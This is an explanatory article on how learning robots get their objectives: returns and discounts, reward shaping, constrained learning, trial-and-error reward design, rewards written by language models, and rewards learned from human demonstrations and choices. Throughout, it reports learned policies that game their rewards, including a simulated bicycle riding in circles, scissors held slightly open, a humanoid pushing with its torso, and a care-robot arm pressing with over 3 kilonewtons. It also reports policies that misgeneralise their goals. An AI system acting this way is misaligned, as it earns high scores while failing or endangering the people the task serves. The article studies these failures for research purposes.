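# Reward design for learning robots: what drives them, who sets their objectives, and how this is governed in military and other high-stakes uses

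## What a reward is and how a robot learns from it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise the total of a number called the reward. In robotics, the system reads sensors, sends commands to motors and receives a reward for the result. Engineers use it when they can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can specify the motor commands that produce it. The first uses on real robots date from the 1990s and involved simple tasks, according to *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026). The method has since reached commercial products. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work on physical machines, lists champion-level drone racing and the walking controllers of four-legged robots from ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston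 Dynamics among the method's successes.

For a robot arm that moves parcels from a belt into a bin, the state at any moment consists of the angles and speeds of its joints and the positions of the parcels. Sensors rarely show all of this, so the arm works from what they do show. An action is one command to the motors. The policy is the rule that turns what the arm senses into an action, and today it is usually a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers. The reward function gives a number for each step, perhaps 1 when a parcel lands in the bin and 0 otherwise, with a small deduction for jerky movement.

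Learning does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.90 if it comes after 10 steps and about 0.37 if it comes after 100. Suppose the arm can either grab the nearest parcel, for a reward of 1 after 10 steps, or first clear a jam, for a reward of 2 after 100 steps. At 0.99, grabbing the parcel is worth more, 0.90 against 0.73. Raising the discount to 0.999 makes clearing the jam worth more, 1.81 against 0.99, even though the rewards are unchanged. The discount applies per step, not per second, so for an arm that takes 50 commands a second, 100 steps is two seconds, and even a discount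 close to 1 can make a fast machine very short-sighted.

The robot learns through repeated attempts. After each one, the training program adds up the rewards and compares the return with what it had predicted from the state the robot was in. It then adjusts the network so that actions that led to a better return than predicted become more likely, and actions that led to a worse one become less likely. Many methods save time by using an estimate of the return from the next state in place of the rest of the attempt. They can do this because the return now equals the reward now plus γ times the return from the next step. The robot must also sometimes try actions that do not look best, or it will not discover when one of them is better.

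Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a single reward value, such as 7, has meaning only through the ranking of behaviours that it helps to produce. Doubling every reward does not change that ranking, but adding 1 to the reward at every step may. If the attempt ends when the arm succeeds, the arm collects more of the added reward by taking longer.

### The task, the reward and what the policy pursues

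Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe reward design using Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent that maximises reward. Alice must first settle what the task is and then find a reward function that conveys it to Bob, and she can fail at either step. Many of the things she cares about have no obvious numerical value. The paper uses an example from earlier work, which asks how many points a robot should lose for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. When a robot earns high reward in a way that fails the intended task, this is called reward hacking.

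The goal a trained policy ends up pursuing can differ from both the task and the reward. If every parcel in training was red, "put parcels in the bin" and "put red things in the bin" earn the same reward, and nothing in training distinguishes them. If the policy later competently puts red things in the bin but ignores brown parcels, that is goal misgeneralisation, even though the reward function was correct throughout.

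Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of ambiguity in small simulated mazes. Their agents saw the maze as an image, earned 1 for reaching an object of a certain colour and shape, and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. The researchers then trained some agents again with a different target. Afterwards they put each agent in mazes with two objects, in pairings it had not seen in training, and recorded which object it reached first.

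The choices were systematic, and a simple score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape mattered more than colour. After the second round of training, the agents still somewhat preferred features that had been rewarded in the first, even when the second target did not share them. So the current reward function does not fully describe an agent that has had earlier training. These experiments used toy mazes and do not show how often this happens in real robots, but the mechanism does not depend on the maze.

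*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives to see whether changing the objective can stop a policy from learning the wrong goal. The usual objective maximises the average return over the training environments, and the paper proves that a policy can come close to that maximum and still pursue the wrong goal. The alternative minimises the worst-case regret, which is the largest gap in any environment between the policy's return and the best return available there. In theory, this prevents the problem. In grid-world tests, existing regret-minimising methods did better than the usual training, though they did not always find the policy that the theory predicts.

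### How often the reward comes, and where the robot practises

A sparse reward comes only at success or failure, which makes it hard to misread but also hard to learn from. If success takes 20 correct two-way choices in a row, random attempts will succeed about once in a million tries, and until one does, every attempt scores equally badly. A dense reward comes at nearly every step, for instance as the gripper gets closer to the parcel, so the training program gets useful feedback from the start. The drawback is that adding these intermediate rewards, which is called reward shaping, also builds in someone's view of how to do the job. Tang and colleagues find that dense, shaped rewards have worked well for walking and navigation. In handling objects, training in simulation has succeeded where engineers could design a dense reward in advance, as in grasping or assembly, and has been less successful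 where the tasks vary more.

Millions of attempts are easy to run in a simulator but hard to run on a real robot, which can wear out, fall over or hit people. Most of the more mature systems in the survey were therefore trained in simulation and then used on the robot with no further training, which engineers call zero-shot transfer. This suits walking and navigation because their physics is fairly easy to simulate. Tang and colleagues found far fewer real-world successes where simulation is poor and training on the real robot is also impractical, as in much work with people nearby. They grade maturity on a six-level scale, from level 0 for work tested only in simulation to level 5 for commercial products. They also warn that many papers report a single real-world trial, which makes the grading partly subjective.

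No simulator copies the world exactly, and a policy can perform worse when it moves to hardware. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* cites earlier work that found such a drop with Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used learning algorithm. One response is to let the robot keep learning after the move. If the policy is frozen instead, the robot runs the same policy that testers examined, though conditions may differ from the test. A policy that keeps learning can correct its mistakes, but it can also drift away from what the testers saw. It also needs a reward while the robot is in use. A simulator program has access to the position of every parcel and can compute the reward exactly, but in a warehouse the reward has to come from sensors, a trained model or a person.

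Robots can also learn without a reward, by copying a person. The person guides the robot's arm through a task, and the training program adjusts the policy to produce the same action in the same situation. The objective is then implicit in the choice of who demonstrates the task and which recordings to keep. When the robot copies imperfectly, its training score measures how closely it matched the person, whereas a reward would measure the results of its actions.

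In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues criticize learning by imitation, writing that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which found new opening sequences in Go. It received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. But in Go winning is the entire task, and simulating a game takes very few resources. Neither is true of work in a kitchen. Tang and colleagues report that human demonstrations are effective in getting robots to learn in the real world, particularly for handling tasks that people can demonstrate fairly easily. Many robots learn from both demonstrations and rewards.

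### Can a reward express any goal?

The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, make a different claim, that maximising reward in a rich enough environment is sufficient to produce the abilities we call intelligence. In their example, a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness has to learn to see, handle utensils and even persuade children to make less mess. They argue that almost any reward would do, including one point for each round pebble collected. Their claim is about abilities and gives no assurance of good behaviour, since their imagined pebble collector also learns to quarry, persuade people and build a corporation. If they are right, the choice of reward matters more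 as robots become more capable.

The reward hypothesis is partly a matter of definition, and mathematicians can test it once the definition is fixed. Abel and colleagues did so for Markov rewards, the standard kind, which depend only on the latest step. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of whole courses of action. For each kind of task, they proved that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward function works. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

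A smaller example shows why. A robot passes two stations in a fixed order and chooses its left or right gripper at each. Its task is to use each gripper once. With a Markov reward, the return is a number for the choice at the first station plus a number for the choice at the second. The returns of left-right and right-left therefore add up to the same total as those of left-left and right-right, so the two good plans cannot both have higher returns than the two bad ones. In this case the problem is easy to fix by including the first choice in the state, so that the reward for the second choice can depend on it.

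Such cases also turned up when Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments. Under nearly every setting they tried, no reward function could express some of the sets. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward function for a known, finite environment or reports that none exists. Their most troubling result for robotics is that a task can have a good reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them, so the designer needs to know where the robot will work.

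Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the exact conditions. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories. Four conditions come from classical decision theory:

- The preferences rank every pair of options, if only as equally good.
- They never run in a circle.
- They do not flip when both options are mixed with the same third outcome at the same odds.
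- Between a better and a worse outcome there is always some gamble that is exactly as good as a middling one.

These four conditions guarantee that a reward exists, but computing it may require the robot's whole history. A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, about time. When the same step is added to the start of two histories, the strength of the preference between them must be multiplied by a factor that depends only on that step. This factor is the discount. A Markov reward and a discount can express the preferences if and only if all five conditions hold.

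Safety limits can break the fourth condition. Say a delivery robot must never enter a certain ward. A fast permitted route is better than a slow permitted one, and both are better than going through the ward. If "never" is absolute, a gamble between the fast route and the ward is worse than the slow route, however small the chance of entering the ward, so no such gamble is exactly as good as the slow route. A penalty in the reward function does not reproduce this, because other rewards can outweigh it. If entering the ward loses 100 points and the short cut gains 1, a policy that maximises expected return will take the short cut whenever the chance of entering is below 1%. Engineers can raise the penalty, or they can state the limit separately as a constraint, which takes them outside the reward hypothesis in its pure form. Bowling and colleagues show that problems with such constraints can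 break both the third and the fourth condition.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) raises a related objection from biology. Bodily variables have lethal limits, so a drive works as a minimum to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximize. The objection is strongest when the minimum is absolute. If a designer would accept a small risk of a flat battery in exchange for enough work, an ordinary reward can represent that trade-off.

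A Markov reward can also fail to capture attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues imagine an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If its designers care enough about predictability, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. That choice depends on the past, so a Markov reward cannot produce it unless the state includes the first result.

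Some goals have several parts. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Combining these into a single number requires deciding how much of one is worth giving up for another. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject the idea that some goods cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) rejected the single number in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a direct reply to Silver and colleagues. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several reward numbers kept separate can pick out any set of deterministic policies, which one number cannot. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes replacing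 the reward function with explicit goals and constraints, partly because reward maximisation makes the resulting behaviour hard to interpret. That remains a minority position. In practice, engineers mostly keep the single number, and somebody decides how to trade the goals off against each other, knowingly or not.

### The people who set the objective

The theory has one Alice. A working robot has several, and each can set part of its objective:

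- The engineer chooses the reward function, the discount, the training environment and the point at which learning stops.
- The labeller judges examples of the robot's behaviour, and those judgements train a reward model, a network that scores behaviour in place of a hand-written formula.
- The operator gives the robot its daily tasks and corrections, which can themselves become rewards if the robot is still learning.
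- The owner decides what the robot is for, and how much speed, wear and risk to accept in return for the work.
- The commander, in military use, sets the purpose of an operation and the limits within which the machine may act.
- The regulator decides what the robot must never do, however much reward it would bring, and what evidence its makers must show before they sell or use it.

Even if each of these people has consistent preferences, the group may not. Suppose the engineer ranks three driving styles, from best to worst, as brisk, smooth, cautious; the owner as smooth, cautious, brisk; and the regulator as cautious, brisk, smooth. By two votes to one, brisk beats smooth, smooth beats cautious, and cautious beats brisk. The majority's preferences are circular, which breaks the second of the five conditions. No reward function can express them, so someone has to decide whose ranking counts.

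## Rewards written as code, by engineers and by language models

A hand-written robot reward is usually a short piece of code that measures a few quantities at each step, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for writing rewards, lists the ones that come with several popular simulated tasks. The reward for Half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Hopper is a single leg, and its reward also includes a bonus for every step it stays up. The reward for an arm that scratches a patient's itch has terms for distance to the target, orientation, speed and contact force, and a penalty for effort.

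The weights set exchange rates between these quantities. Take a wheeled delivery robot that receives 50 commands a second and has this reward at each step:

r = 1 × speed − 0.2 × power − 20 × bump

Speed is in metres per second, power is in hundreds of watts, and bump is 1 if the robot hits something at that step and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot draws 100 watts at 1 m/s and 300 watts at 1.5 m/s. It earns 0.8 per step at the lower speed and 0.9 at the higher one, a difference of 0.1 per step, or 5 per second. If the engineer raised the weight on power from 0.2 to 0.3, the robot would earn more by driving slowly, 0.7 per step against 0.6.

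Driving fast earns the robot an extra 20 in reward every four seconds. Ignoring the discount, it therefore raises total reward as long as it causes fewer than 900 extra bumps an hour, even though the penalty of 20 per bump looks large next to weights of 1 and 0.2. The engineer who chose 20 probably did not intend this. Moving the break-even point to one extra bump an hour would require a penalty of 18,000. The break-even point also depends on settings that seem unrelated to safety. If someone doubles the number of commands per second without changing the weights, the robot collects its speed reward twice as often, and the penalty for a bump falls by half relative to the speed reward.

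Raising the weight to 18,000 creates another problem, because training can get stuck on a policy that stands still. An untrained policy bumps into things constantly, and with such a large penalty, almost any attempt to drive scores below the 0 it would earn by standing still.

Some designers multiply reward terms instead of adding them. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, rewards walking with a product of terms for upright posture, speed and low effort. A robot lying on the floor therefore receives almost no reward at any speed, whereas in a sum, enough speed can make up for bad posture.

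### Rewarding progress without changing the task

A common kind of shaping rewards progress towards a goal, which can produce unintended behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with an added reward for getting closer, and it learned to ride in circles.

Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from its goal. It earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer, loses nothing for moving away, and earns 10 points for arriving, which ends the attempt. If future rewards aren't discounted, driving straight to the goal earns 20 points. Driving in a circle 2 metres across earns about 2 points per lap, because the robot gets 2 metres closer during half of each lap and loses nothing during the other half. After 11 laps it has earned more than it would have by driving straight to the goal, and it can keep circling.

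Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards avoid this problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives a number for each state, for instance a higher number nearer the goal. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. Over three steps, the added rewards come to

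(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Here Φ₀ is the potential of the starting state, Φ₁ the potential one step later, and so on. The terms in Φ₁ and Φ₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. After n steps only γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀ remains. If the robot runs indefinitely, γⁿ shrinks to 0, and so does the first term. If the attempt ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0, so the first term is again 0. The added rewards therefore total −Φ₀, which depends only on where the robot started. The return of every policy from that state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

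A robot that drives in a circle returns to the potential it started with, so with a discount of 1 its shaping rewards for the lap add up to zero. With a smaller discount, a robot can receive shaping reward for standing still. If γ is 0.99 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal, a robot parked 100 metres away receives 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 at every step. Parking gives it no advantage in shaping reward, because over an endless attempt those rewards have a discounted total of 100, the same as a robot receives from shaping by driving to the goal. But if the training program stops attempts at a time limit and the designer forgets to set the last potential to 0, the total depends on where the robot was when time ran out, and the guarantee no longer holds.

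An added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can make that policy much easier to find. If Φ equaled the best return available from each state, the best action would earn a combined reward of 0 on average and every worse action would earn less, so the robot would not have to look beyond the next step. No designer knows that function in advance, but a rough guess at it can still help.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other kind of added reward for moving between states may make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The paper traces some well-known shaping "bugs" to such rewards and gives methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later extended the result to describe every change to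 a reward that leaves a given task's best policies unchanged.

Many robot rewards do not use this form. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts it with direct shaping, in which the robot receives the current value of Φ at every step instead of the improvement in Φ. A robot rewarded directly for standing upright keeps receiving that reward for as long as it stands, whether or not it is doing its job. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but training may never reach that policy, and the shaping does not correct an ordinary reward that is wrong.

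### Setting a limit instead of a price

An engineer who cannot say what a bump is worth may still be able to say how many are acceptable. Constrained reinforcement learning uses that number directly. It keeps a separate count of the cost, here bumps per hour, and solves this problem:

maximise expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ d

where d is the limit. The usual method turns the limit back into a penalty, but lets the training program find its size. The program trains the policy to maximise

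return − λ × (cost − d)

where the multiplier λ (lambda) acts as the price of a bump. From time to time it measures the cost and adjusts the price by a small step size η (eta):

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (cost − d))

The penalty for each collision rises when the robot bumps into things more often than the limit allows and falls, though never below 0, when it does so less often.

Suppose the delivery robot causes 10 bumps an hour when it drives fast and none when it drives slowly, and the limit is one an hour. Driving fast earns an extra 18,000 in reward an hour. When the penalty is 20 per bump, the robot drives fast and breaks the limit, so the penalty rises. Once it passes 1,800, the penalty for ten bumps exceeds the extra reward, so the robot slows down and the penalty falls again. The best policy within the limit is to drive fast a tenth of the time. No fixed penalty would single out that policy,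 because the best policy is always to drive fast below 1,800 and always to drive slowly above it, while at exactly 1,800 every mixture of the two earns the same.

An owner or a regulator can understand and argue about a limit of "one bump an hour", which they can hardly do with a weight of 1,800. But the limit applies to the average, so ten bumps in one hour and none in the next nine would satisfy it. The policy also breaks the limit while it is learning, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be on a real robot. The penalty weight can also oscillate for a long time before it settles. Where a single violation is unacceptable, engineers need an additional safeguard, such as a separate controller that blocks the forbidden action even if the policy selects it.

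### How experts choose the numbers

Most people adjust the reward's weights until the robot does what they want. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward. An earlier survey, which they cite, found that trial and error was used in every publication it covered on learning to drive.

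Booth and colleagues studied the effects in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world in which a simulated agent must stay fed for as many of 200 steps as it can. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

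Booth and colleagues first trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. They then lowered the discount, a setting of the learning algorithm, from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings were nearly unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. With one of the rewards, agents spent an average of about 94,000 steps fed over the whole of training at a discount of 0.8, and about 13,000 at 0.99. Switching to a different algorithm had similar effects. One reward gave 232,055 fed steps with one algorithm and 107 with another. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. The designer has fitted the reward to one learning set-up, and it may fail when someone updates the software.

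They then gave 30 people an hour each to design a reward and choose an algorithm for the same task. More than half were PhD students, and everyone had at least passed a course that covered the subject in depth. The available algorithms could all learn from the plain task score, yet 97% of the participants added shaping. The final reward did not encode the task for 53% of all participants. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones.

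One participant, for example, set the reward to 1 for being fed and not thirsty, which they considered best, and to −1 for being hungry and thirsty. They judged that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, so they gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being fed but thirsty. Each number seems sensible for a single moment, but the agent adds them up. It can collect 0.3 at most steps by staying at the water and drinking. If it walks to the food, it risks becoming thirsty on the way and receiving −1 per step until it gets back to the water. The best policy under this reward is therefore to drink indefinitely. As with the circling bicycle, the agent can repeatedly collect a reward for being in a state. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants ranked states in this way, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

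The researchers also report that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) overfitted their rewards, but their test was fairly loose. They retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms in place of the participant's own. They counted a final reward as overfit if any of that person's earlier rewards did much better with any of the three. The 53% figure is firmer because they calculated the best policy for each reward directly. Both figures come from a one-hour session on one toy task with four numbers to set. A professional team would have more time, but also more numbers to get right.

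### Language models take over the trial and error

Since 2023 researchers have handed much of this work to large language models, which can write code from a description in ordinary English. The best-known system is Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced that year. It works in a loop:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes a batch of different reward functions.
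2. The system trains a policy in simulation under each one.
3. It scores every policy on the task and keeps the reward whose policy did best.
4. The language model receives a summary of how each term of that reward changed during training, and writes a new batch.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one run in which a robot arm had to press a button. All eight rewards in the first batch ran without errors, but the policies they produced ranged from one that never succeeded to one that succeeded 89% of the time.

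Eureka's feedback is numerical, so it cannot distinguish between two policies with the same score, even if one behaves badly. In an example from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package and push it to a target, but Eureka's reward produced a policy that threw the package there. The paper's system, Reward Design Agent, adds a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to examine videos of the trained policy.

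The system first splits the instruction into subtasks, such as walking to the package, placing both hands on it and pushing. After training, the vision-language model gives each subtask a score from 0 to 1 and a written explanation. The system keeps the reward with the highest average score, then rewrites both the subtasks and the code. At one point the humanoid was pushing the package with its torso. The model gave the hand-placement subtask 0.5, with the explanation that hand contact was weak. The next version of the code multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact of whichever hand was touching it less, so pushing with the torso earned nothing for forward movement.

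On four humanoid tasks, Reward Design Agent scored 0.70 for following the instruction, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the benchmark's human-written rewards. Its 42% completion rate was slightly below Eureka's but well above the 8% for the human-written rewards. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the two automated systems had similar success rates, 90% and 87%, compared with 74% for the human-written rewards. Most of the improvement in following instructions came from the videos, which raised the score from 0.35 to 0.82 in a test on two tasks.

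The comparison is less unfavourable to people than it looks. The benchmark's designers wrote their rewards for the goal of each task, before Lee and colleagues wrote the humanoid instructions, which included details such as pushing gently. GPT-4.1 judged how well each policy followed its instruction, and a language model from the same company had guided the search. The generated rewards still have a large advantage over the human ones in success rates, which do not depend on GPT-4.1's judgments.

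Style of movement is hard to capture even with video. As Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROOT*, a four-legged robot told to trot can earn a high reward for moving forward while pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind legs. Their system keeps a record of every reward it has tried and uses a video model's criticism to decide which one to revise. Human judges preferred its results to those of other systems in 51–63% of comparisons, the lower end of which is close to chance. When the task was to make a four-legged robot crawl sideways like a crab, the video model rated their policy 4.44 out of 5 and an older system's policy 2.72. But the older system scored higher, 65% against 48%, on a measure based on when each foot touched the ground.

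### Higher scores and worse behaviour

Each of these papers tests its own system in its own way, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced a benchmark, BIRD, to compare methods under the same conditions. The researchers ran six published methods on 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Five of the methods, including Eureka and Reward Design Agent, trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which evolves several groups of rewards in parallel, did best overall. None of the other five methods was consistently better than the rest.

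The researchers also tested 30 separate design choices, some from earlier papers and some of their own. Only four clearly helped, and they were simple:

- testing the saved version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward, instead of the last version;
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model;
- ranking the rewards by task success;
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its work.

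The researchers built two new methods by adding a few simple choices to Reward Design Agent, and these came first and second overall. The reported gains from many of the more elaborate ideas in this literature may therefore depend on the particular tasks and code their inventors used to test them.

Later rounds of revision brought less and less improvement, probably because the model was mostly adjusting weights. They also did not bring the generated rewards closer to the ones that came with the benchmarks. The researchers checked this on ten robot-arm tasks, using a distance measure that ignores potential-based shaping. The best reward moved significantly closer to the benchmark's own in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and further away in ten. A reward's distance from the benchmark's own had almost no bearing on how well the policy performed. This fits Booth and colleagues' finding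 that a reward can suit a learning algorithm without describing the task more accurately.

Two of the researchers then watched 257 video clips and rated whether the robot had done the task and whether it had done it naturally. They rated 67 policies for walking and crawling on HumanoidBench. Nine had earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the robots flailed, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To test whether the learning algorithm was to blame, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the nine learned policies. So the fault lay in the benchmark's human-written reward, even though it multiplied terms for posture, speed and effort instead of adding them.

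The most worrying case was the simulated robot arm that scratches a patient's itch. One policy earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reward had a term for contact force, but including a term does not ensure that its weight is high enough to prevent such behavior.

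Two raters, both of them authors, are too few to measure how often this happens. They also agreed less about naturalness than about whether the robot had completed the task. On the tasks they rated for both completion and naturalness, they gave 75 clips high marks for completion, and only 11 of these got low marks for naturalness. But it is easy to see that a humanoid hopping backwards is not walking, or that a care robot should not press that hard.

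Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, counted failures among generated rewards on 20 simulated tasks for robot hands. Of Eureka's rewards, 21.2% gave no useful learning signal, meaning that neither reward nor success rose above zero, and 10.4% led to reward hacking. For URDP, a later method that needs fewer trials, the figures were 12.6% and 4.7%. In a task that required opening a pair of scissors, the language model added a reward for the scissors being open, and the policy held them slightly open to keep collecting it.

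Yang and colleagues built a competing method and do not report the same count for their own method, so their figures call for some caution. A hacked reward is also harder to notice than one that produces no learning. The loop discards a reward that produces no learning, and only computing time is wasted. A hacked reward produces a high return, so the loop discards it only if the score that ranks the policies is lower for hacking than for doing the task.

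Yang and colleagues' remedy is to work out beforehand which reward terms affect success. They trained policies on 14 of the tasks with many different weightings, estimated a graph of cause and effect from the results, and told the language model to leave out any term with no path to success. On the six remaining tasks, the rewards the model wrote without any feedback led to an average success rate of 85%, compared with 9% when it had to guess the graph. The method saves time on each new task but requires the earlier training runs. They did not train a policy on a real robot, but they checked the rewards on recordings of one under human control, and the rewards scored successful attempts above failed ones about 96% of the time.

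### Who sets the objective when a model writes the code?

The instruction "push the package to the target" leaves much of the reward unspecified. In the code from Reward Design Agent, the humanoid earns the most reward when the package moves at 0.40 metres per second, though the instruction did not mention speed. The language model set that speed, the terms of the reward and all their weights.

The loop keeps whichever reward produces the best score, so whoever defines the score has more influence over the result than whoever writes the instruction. In Eureka, that is the person who wrote the task's success test. In Reward Design Agent, GPT-5 both writes the rewards and scores videos of the trained policies, so it judges the results of its own code. In BIRD, people who looked at the videos found that some task descriptions were inaccurate and that some camera angles hid the outcome from the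 judging model, which had scored the clips anyway.

More careful instructions sometimes help. DrEureka, a follow-up to Eureka, adds a request for smooth and stable motion to the prompt, and Lee and colleagues cite it as evidence that such requests reduce reward hacking. But Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, found that even a very detailed description often fails. They used simulations of setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and controlling self-driving cars in traffic. Each problem had two "true" rewards, which represented what a person might want. The researchers showed one language model the code of the true reward and had it write a detailed description. A language model then wrote a new reward from that description without being able to test it. The researchers compared how the true and new rewards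 ranked the same 500 courses of events, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

In the traffic problem, one true reward was the average speed of all the vehicles, and the language model reproduced its ranking perfectly from the detailed description. The other true reward balanced speed against keeping a safe distance, and there the agreement was only 0.17. For one of the insulin objectives it was 0.21, hardly better than the 0.16 the model achieved with no description of the objective. These are not robot-arm tasks, and in Eureka's loop the model could have revised its code. Still, the traffic results suggest that a language model can learn a single aim from a text much more easily than the relative weight of two aims.

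Engineers can keep more control over the reward. In Language to Rewards, another system from 2023, they write the reward terms in advance, the language model only sets the weights, and a person types corrections after seeing the result. In all these systems the reward is ordinary code that a person can read, so an engineer can work out how many seconds of driving a bump is worth, as in the delivery example, before anyone trains a policy on it.

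Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead had a language model read the same descriptions and choose between pairs of imagined outcomes, and the program then fitted the weights to those choices. This raised agreement on the insulin objective from 0.21 to 0.84, but agreement on the balance between speed and distance reached only 0.20.

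## Rewards learned from human choices and from video

Engineers can also fit a reward to what people do or choose instead of writing it themselves. Most methods that learn from choices use those of people, though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a language model's. In inverse reinforcement learning, people demonstrate a task and a program looks for a reward that would explain their actions. A learned reward gives the robot more than direct imitation does, because it can also rank actions in situations that nobody demonstrated.

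Some rule has to connect rewards to behaviour. A common one, called maximum entropy, assumes that people choose partly at random but favour good paths:

probability of a path ∝ exp(reward of the path)

Suppose a person carries a cup of coffee across a desk ten times, going around an open laptop nine times and straight over it once. If these are the only two paths, the rule fits best when the exponential of the difference in reward is 9, so the reward for going around must be ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than the reward for going over.

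The 2.2 could be a penalty for holding a coffee cup over a laptop, holding anything over a laptop, holding liquid over electronics, or crossing the middle of the desk. All four rewards fit the recordings equally well. With the first, the robot would carry a glass of water straight over a phone. With the second, it would take a detour around the laptop even when carrying a notebook. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses the cup and the laptop to show how a learned reward can match the demonstrations and still miss what the person meant.

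More demonstrations help only if they distinguish between the explanations, for instance by showing the person carrying a notebook over the laptop. Some rewards cannot be told apart however long the program watches. Potential-based shaping changes a reward without changing the best behaviour, so watching someone who always behaves optimally cannot reveal it. A reward of zero everywhere also fits such a person, since it makes every behaviour equally good. The maximum-entropy rule excludes the zero reward here, because under that rule a zero reward would predict five trips each way. But if the person went around the laptop out of habit, the program would still record a penalty.

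Amin and colleagues use a language model to try to choose between the explanations. The model compares the demonstrations with paths from an ordinary planner and describes the difference in words, such as keeping liquids away from electronics. When the robot later encounters a new object, the language model matches it to an object from training, and the robot applies the reward it has already learned. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or name. The method relies on the language model's estimate of what people usually want, which is good for common preferences, such as keeping coffee away from laptops, but worse for an owner with unusual ones.

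### Learning from comparisons

Many people can judge a movement that they could not demonstrate. In preference learning, they watch two attempts and say which is better, and a program fits a score to their answers. It usually uses the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Here R_A and R_B are the scores of the two attempts. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

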